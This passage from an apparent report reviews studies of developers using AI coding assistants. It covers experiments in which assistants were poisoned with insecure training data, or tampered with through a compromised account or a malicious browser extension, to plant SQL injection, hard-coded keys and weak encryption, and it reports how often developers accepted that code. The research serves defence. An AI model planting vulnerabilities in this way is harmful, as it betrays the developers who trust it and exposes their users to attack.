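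Fixed rules can check some parts of an answer. Software can look up a package in its registry or a CVE identifier in the catalogue, and it can flag any source older than a year. It can't recognise a slightly inadequate recommendation. "Put each letter between markers and tell the model to treat it as data" contains no forbidden phrase or false statement, but it is inadequate because of what it leaves out. The operator could require every answer about injection to mention permissions, but the sentence "Once the markers are in place, permissions matter less" would satisfy that rule and still be bad advice.

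## Developers working with a tampered assistant

Filters and fixed rules let some bad advice through, so developers have to catch it themselves. To find out how often they do, researchers have secretly tampered with study participants' assistants. The participants were writing programs rather than asking for security advice, but the results are the closest available evidence on P(accepted | wrong), the chance that a developer accepts a wrong answer.

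### Three tasks with a poisoned tool

Oh, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands*, recruited 30 professional developers from three companies, with an average of ten years' programming experience. Ten used a generation tool, which writes code from a description in English, and ten used a completion tool, which suggests how to continue the code a developer is typing. The other ten had no AI tool and relied mostly on web searches. Both tools ran on a model that the researchers had trained on insecure examples. The researchers did not tell the participants this, and asked them to work as if they were responsible for a real application.

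The developers had three tasks:

1. Encrypt users' Social Security numbers. The model suggested writing a fixed key into the code, where anyone who reads the code can find it, and using a weak encryption mode that can leave patterns in the data visible.
2. Fetch student records from a database. The suggested query was open to SQL injection.
3. Look up a website's IP address by running a system command. The suggested setting could let an attacker add other commands.

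The table shows how many developers handed in insecure code and, in brackets, how many of these had taken it from the tool.

| Flaw | Generation tool | Completion tool | No tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed encryption key | 10 of 10 (9) | 8 of 10 (4) | 4 of 9 |
| Weak encryption mode | 8 of 10 (8) | 3 of 10 (3) | 1 of 9 |
| SQL injection | 9 of 10 (9) | 8 of 10 (3) | 9 of 10 |
| Command injection | 7 of 10 (7) | 5 of 10 (3) | 2 of 10 |
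| Total | 34 of 40 (33) | 24 of 40 (13) | 16 of 38 |

The generation tool therefore produced 97% of its group's insecure results, and the completion tool produced 54% of its group's. But some developers would have made the same mistakes without a tool. All nine insecure database queries in the generation group came from the tool, yet nine of the ten developers without a tool also wrote insecure queries. The generation tool probably mattered more for the other three flaws, which appeared in 25 of 30 results with it and 7 of 28 without a tool.

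Oh and colleagues found a statistically significant difference between the groups, but their test appears to treat all 118 results as independent. Pooling the results this way reproduces the published test value of 15.5. Most developers contributed four results, and someone who copies one suggestion is likely to copy the next, so the evidence is weaker than the test result suggests. Counting developers instead of results still shows a clear difference. Seven of the ten developers with the generation tool had all four flaws in their code, compared with one of ten in each of the other groups.

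No participant in the experiment had an untampered assistant. An ordinary model might also have suggested some of this insecure code, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the poisoning from the effect of using any code-generation tool.

The developers without a tool did better for reasons other than security knowledge. Eight of them avoided command injection by leaving a setting at its safe default without thinking about it. Four found the same web page, which happened to contain a sound encryption example. The completion tool did less damage than the generation tool partly because its users also tended to start with a web search and paste in what they found. One of them had already chosen a secure encryption mode, but while fixing an unrelated error he accepted the tool's suggestion and switched to the weak mode.

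Twelve of the 30 participants worked in cybersecurity. None of the eight experts with a poisoned tool used a secure key, compared with two of the twelve other developers with a poisoned tool. The groups are too small to show that experts do worse, but the result gives reason to doubt NIST's assumption that expert readers will recognise a chatbot's errors. When the researchers asked afterwards, most of the experts knew about the security problems but said they had concentrated on getting the program to work in the time they had.

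One expert wrote a filter against command injection, and Oh and colleagues counted the result as secure. The code printed in their paper rejects only two characters, so that judgment may be too lenient.

### A compromised account or browser extension

In *Beware EviLLM* (2026), Ryu, Chung and colleagues tested a different kind of tampering, which leaves the model unchanged. Their participants used ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, to write two Python programs. One stored visitors' comments for a website and displayed the latest five, and the other encrypted and decrypted text. Eight participants used a compromised account, and 13 used a browser with a malicious extension.

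Seven of the eight participants in the compromised account group and ten of the 13 in the extension group handed in code with both planted vulnerabilities. The combined rate is 17 of 21, or 81%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 60% to 92%. Pooling the groups gives a rough estimate because the two attacks work differently, and one may be easier to notice than the other. The participants also differed, since all eight in the account group were master's students while seven of the 13 in the extension group were studying for a bachelor's degree. The separate 95% intervals are about 53% to 98% for the compromised account and 50% to 92% for the extension.

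These intervals cover only the uncertainty from the small sample. The participants were unpaid volunteers, mostly graduate students with security training. Most rated their programming skill as intermediate or advanced, and none as expert. Working developers might do better or worse.

The remaining four participants handed in neither vulnerability, but they had not detected the attack. Ryu and colleagues attribute two of these cases to shortcomings in the attack. The third participant typed the code by hand instead of pasting it. The fourth noticed something odd when pasting but thought it was left over from the previous participant. So 81% of participants handed in the planted code, and none of the 21 recognised the tampering. Every participant handed in either both vulnerabilities or neither, which also suggests that the outcome depended on whether the attack worked. If participants had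 been finding flaws by reading the code, some would probably have caught one and missed the other.

But people can catch such attacks. Ryu and colleagues left 22 people out of the main results because they had used an early version of the extension, which often failed. Four of them resisted the tampering. One recognised the SQL injection and asked ChatGPT to avoid it, and another investigated after the browser marked the page as not secure. Someone in the main experiment saw a similar warning but handed in the vulnerable code. Across both rounds, four people resisted and 22 handed in at least one planted vulnerability, so about 15% of these 26 caught the attack. This figure is rough, since the improved extension may have been harder to notice.

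The experiment had no control group with an untampered ChatGPT, so it does not show how many participants would have handed in vulnerable code anyway. The tasks did not require a security review. Participants had unlimited time, but most spent only about 30 minutes on the programming.

Afterwards, 13 of the 21 said they had "rarely" or "never" considered that ChatGPT's answers might be malicious or harmful. By contrast, 17 said they had definitely or probably considered that the answers might contain errors. Those who had thought about malicious answers missed fewer vulnerabilities, with a correlation of −0.44 (p = 0.04). This is weak support for awareness training, because Ryu and colleagues examined nine factors. If none of them had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one such result would be:

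1 − 0.95⁹ ≈ 0.37

The participants who avoided the vulnerabilities also did so by accident, so awareness is unlikely to be the reason.

### Assistants without tampering

The best-known evidence that AI assistants make code less secure comes from an older experiment. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 33 participants access to OpenAI's Codex and had 14 others work without it. Two thirds of all participants were undergraduates. The participants with Codex wrote less secure code on four of the five tasks. For example, 36% of them left a database query open to SQL injection, compared with 7% of those without it.

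Across all five tasks combined, access to Codex roughly halved the odds of a secure solution. The p-value was 0.056, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, so this result is less certain than the abstract's "significantly less secure code" suggests.

On every task, participants with Codex rated their answers as more secure, on average, than participants without it did. Codex users who trusted it less tended to write more secure code, but this finding is based on very few people. On a task about signing messages, only one of the 33 Codex users had a secure solution. That person rated their trust at 1.0, while those with insecure solutions averaged 3.53. On a task about restricting access to files, the four Codex users with secure solutions averaged 1.5, and those with insecure ones averaged 4.0.

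Other trials have not consistently found that assistants make code less secure. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) summarises two of them. In one, students with an assistant produced at most 10% more critical security bugs than students without one. In the other, participants with the coding assistant GitHub Copilot wrote more secure code than those without it on the harder problem and did about as well on the easier one.

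In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) had 159 developers build part of a web application with the free version of Google's Gemini, the paid version or no AI. The security of the code did not differ significantly between the three groups, but more experienced programmers wrote more secure code. The researchers chose the sample size to have an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, so they could easily have missed a smaller one.

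Mousavi and colleagues had 44 professionals complete one task with Copilot and another without it. On the harder task, 20 of 22 developers produced a working program with Copilot, compared with 10 of 22 without it, and the average time fell from 62 minutes to 23. But none of the programs was fully secure, with or without Copilot. On the easier task, every developer left out the check that a server's certificate matches its name. Because every program failed the overall security standard, it could not show whether Copilot made a difference. The counts of individual flaws were similar with and without Copilot. For instance, 18 developers with Copilot and 19 without it used an outdated encryption protocol or failed to specify a version.

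These trials and the poisoning experiment suggest that an assistant's effect depends largely on the code it offers. Many developers wrote insecure code without an assistant, and an ordinary one sometimes made little difference. The generation tool in Oh and colleagues' experiment did more damage because it repeatedly suggested insecure code, which developers kept using.

### What developers believe and what they accept

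Mousavi and colleagues told participants in advance that their code would be judged on security. After each task, they asked whether the participant had solved it securely. Only 3 of 44 developers said no after working with Copilot, and 8 of 44 after working without it. Some of the others may have been unsure, but most expressed confidence in code that was insecure. The difference between the conditions was not statistically significant, so AI may not be the main cause of the overconfidence.

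Oh and colleagues' participants had the same problem. Developers without an AI tool were more confident about the database task than those with one, although nine of the ten without one got it wrong. All ten developers with the generation tool rated the IP-address task "very easy", but seven of them handed in insecure code.

Developers appear more cautious in surveys. Oh and colleagues also surveyed 238 people, mostly computer science students. Only 12.2% said they often trusted code from generation tools, and nobody said they always did. In the laboratory, the ten developers with a code-generation tool used its insecure suggestions in 33 of 40 cases. These developers had not answered the survey, so the figures don't show that individuals contradicted themselves.

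The reasons survey respondents gave for their distrust help explain the gap. They mostly complained that generated code contained bugs or did not do what they wanted, and only three mentioned security. A developer with these worries will run the code and stop worrying once it works. One participant in the laboratory rejected two of the tool's suggestions because he was unsure the tool was reliable, but said he would use its code if he knew that it worked. This kind of distrust offers little protection against planted code that works as expected.

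Respondents also overestimated their knowledge. Of the 238 respondents, 81.5% reported some experience in computer security, but when given two short pieces of code, only 8.4% found the flaws in both.

Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026), in *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, found that participants worried that AI advice on security might be outdated or introduce vulnerabilities, yet frequently pasted in the AI's code. The researchers asked 80 freelance developers to write the registration feature of a website and told half of them to store the passwords securely. Of the 40 given this instruction, 31 (77.5%) said they would have done so anyway, but only 6 (15%) of the other 40 handed in a working program that protected the passwords at the first attempt.

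Other surveys and interviews have found similar results. Most of the 269 respondents in *Tab, Tab, Bug* (2026) said they had encountered insecure suggestions in practice, but many judged code by whether it looked plausible. The 15 professionals in *From Preventive to Reactive* trusted routine and security-critical code to a similar degree. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) cites an industry survey in which 56.4% of respondents called insecure suggestions common.

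*Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026) reviews earlier research, including a study of developers who mistrusted AI's security but rarely found problems. The problems may have been rare, or the developers may have missed them, and their own reports are not enough to tell which.

### Trust that fits the tool

A developer can accept nearly everything an accurate advisor tells her without trusting it too much. In an invented example, an advisor gives 95 right answers and 5 wrong ones, and three developers respond differently.

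| Developer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Total accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Rejects one answer in five at random | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Checks each answer | 93 | 1 | 94 |

The developer who rejects answers at random trusts the advisor least, but rejects 19 good answers for every bad one. The developer who checks answers accepts more of them and still makes fewer mistakes. A survey question about trust could therefore rank the three developers in the wrong order. The important measure is whether a developer accepts right answers more often than wrong ones.

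The tampering experiments could not measure whether participants' trust matched the assistants' accuracy, because the assistants were set up to give insecure suggestions on the points the researchers graded. A participant who accepted everything would have had the same result as one who was good at spotting small errors but missed the insecure suggestion. To measure the match, researchers would have to mix right and wrong answers and record how often people accept each kind.

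Past accuracy is also a poor guide once someone has tampered with an assistant. Leading models now answer most direct security questions well, so a developer may have good reason to trust hers. If an attacker then changes only its answers about file uploads, she is still right to trust it on every other topic, but her experience gives her no warning about this one. She would need evidence about the particular answer, such as an independent source. *From Preventive to Reactive* cites automation research showing that people tend to become more biased towards trusting a system when it usually works well, which makes its occasional failures harder to notice.

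### Instructions, warnings and reviews

A single sentence made a large difference in Yardim and colleagues' study of 80 freelancers. The researchers divided them into four groups of 20 and asked for another attempt when someone's first submission left the passwords unprotected.

| Instruction | Asked to try again |
|---|---|
| None | 15 of 20 |
| Use an AI tool | 17 of 20 |
| Store passwords securely | 3 of 20 |
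| Do both | 6 of 20 |

Thirty-two of the 40 people who did not receive the security instruction had to try again, compared with 9 of the 40 who received it. Telling people to use AI did not by itself improve security.

Yardim and colleagues also found that developers who used AI while following the security instruction scored higher than those who did not use AI, but this does not establish that AI helped them. In the group given both instructions, all six developers who had to try again had also ignored the instruction to use AI, so they may have been less careful about instructions in general.

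The assistants in that study had not been tampered with. In *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers' Security Behavior* (2025), Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini tested three ways to protect developers from a manipulated assistant: security prompts, warnings about insecure AI suggestions, and official guidelines on storing passwords. Seventy-six freelancers wrote code to store passwords, and in three of the four conditions a chatbot resembling ChatGPT suggested the outdated method MD5. According to *From Preventive to Reactive*, prompts and guidelines reduced the use of insecure code.

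However, 32% of the people who received a warning still accepted a weak method, often confident that it was secure. If a quarter of the participants received the warning, this was 6 of 19 people, with a 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 54%. A substantial risk therefore remains even when the warning is about the suggestion on the screen.

Warnings may also lose their effect with repetition. *Safety Nudges* (2026), a study of warnings shown to chatbot users, cites earlier research in which people paid less and less attention to repeated security warnings, and recommends interrupting users only for serious concerns. It did not establish whether its own warnings changed what people did.

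Asking the assistant to review its code can also help. Mousavi and colleagues reopened 38 of their participants' Copilot conversations and asked Copilot to improve the code according to security best practices. On the easier task, it fixed 13 of 14 outdated or unspecified protocol versions and the only program that accepted any certificate. It added the missing server name check in 42% of cases. On the harder task, it gave some useful recommendations but did not properly fix any of the flaws.

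The researchers wrote these requests themselves, so the results do not show how often developers would ask for a review or act on it. During the experiment, one participant asked Copilot to review the code, received several security recommendations and handed in the program without fixing the flaws. If an attacker controls the account, the tampering can also affect the review.

*From Preventive to Reactive* describes another remedy, which is to show people several answers that could contradict one another. When researchers tried this, participants relied on the model less and understood the material better. Comparing answers could expose a hallucination that changes from one answer to the next, but it probably would not expose a false claim on a planted page that the advisor retrieves every time.

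These trials did not test whether citations or statements of uncertainty make developers more likely to reject bad security advice. A developer can check a citation, but she may also trust the advice because it has one and not check. A stated confidence level helps only if it is lower for wrong answers than for right ones, and an attacker who controls the output can make a false answer sound certain.

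### Accepting code and accepting advice

Developers may catch bad security advice more readily than participants in these experiments caught bad code. A participant could paste in a few lines, see that they worked and hand them in without understanding them. A developer who reads that a filter will stop malicious documents still has to decide whether to believe the claim, how to apply the filter and what else to do, which gives her more chances to notice a problem. She has also asked about security, so she may be more alert than someone who only wants a working program, as the freelancers' response to a one-sentence instruction suggests.

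But she may have asked because she does not know the answer. Bad advice can also affect a whole design, while bad code may affect only one function. If the online shop's developer relies on a filter and lets the bot issue refunds, every line of her code may be correct, and a scanner would find nothing wrong.

A little evidence comes from written material. *From Preventive to Reactive* cites research in which security experts usually preferred AI-assisted summaries of incidents, although more than half needed factual corrections. Those experts could check a summary against the facts of an incident, whereas the shop's developer would be judging a recommendation about attacks that have not happened yet.

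In a direct experiment, researchers would give some developers an honest advisor and others a tampered one, and ask them all to design a bot that reads customers' letters. Experts would then grade the designs without knowing which advisor each developer had used. If 30% of designs were unsafe with the honest advisor and 60% with the tampered one, researchers would need about 42 developers in each group, rather than the ten that Oh and colleagues had, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.
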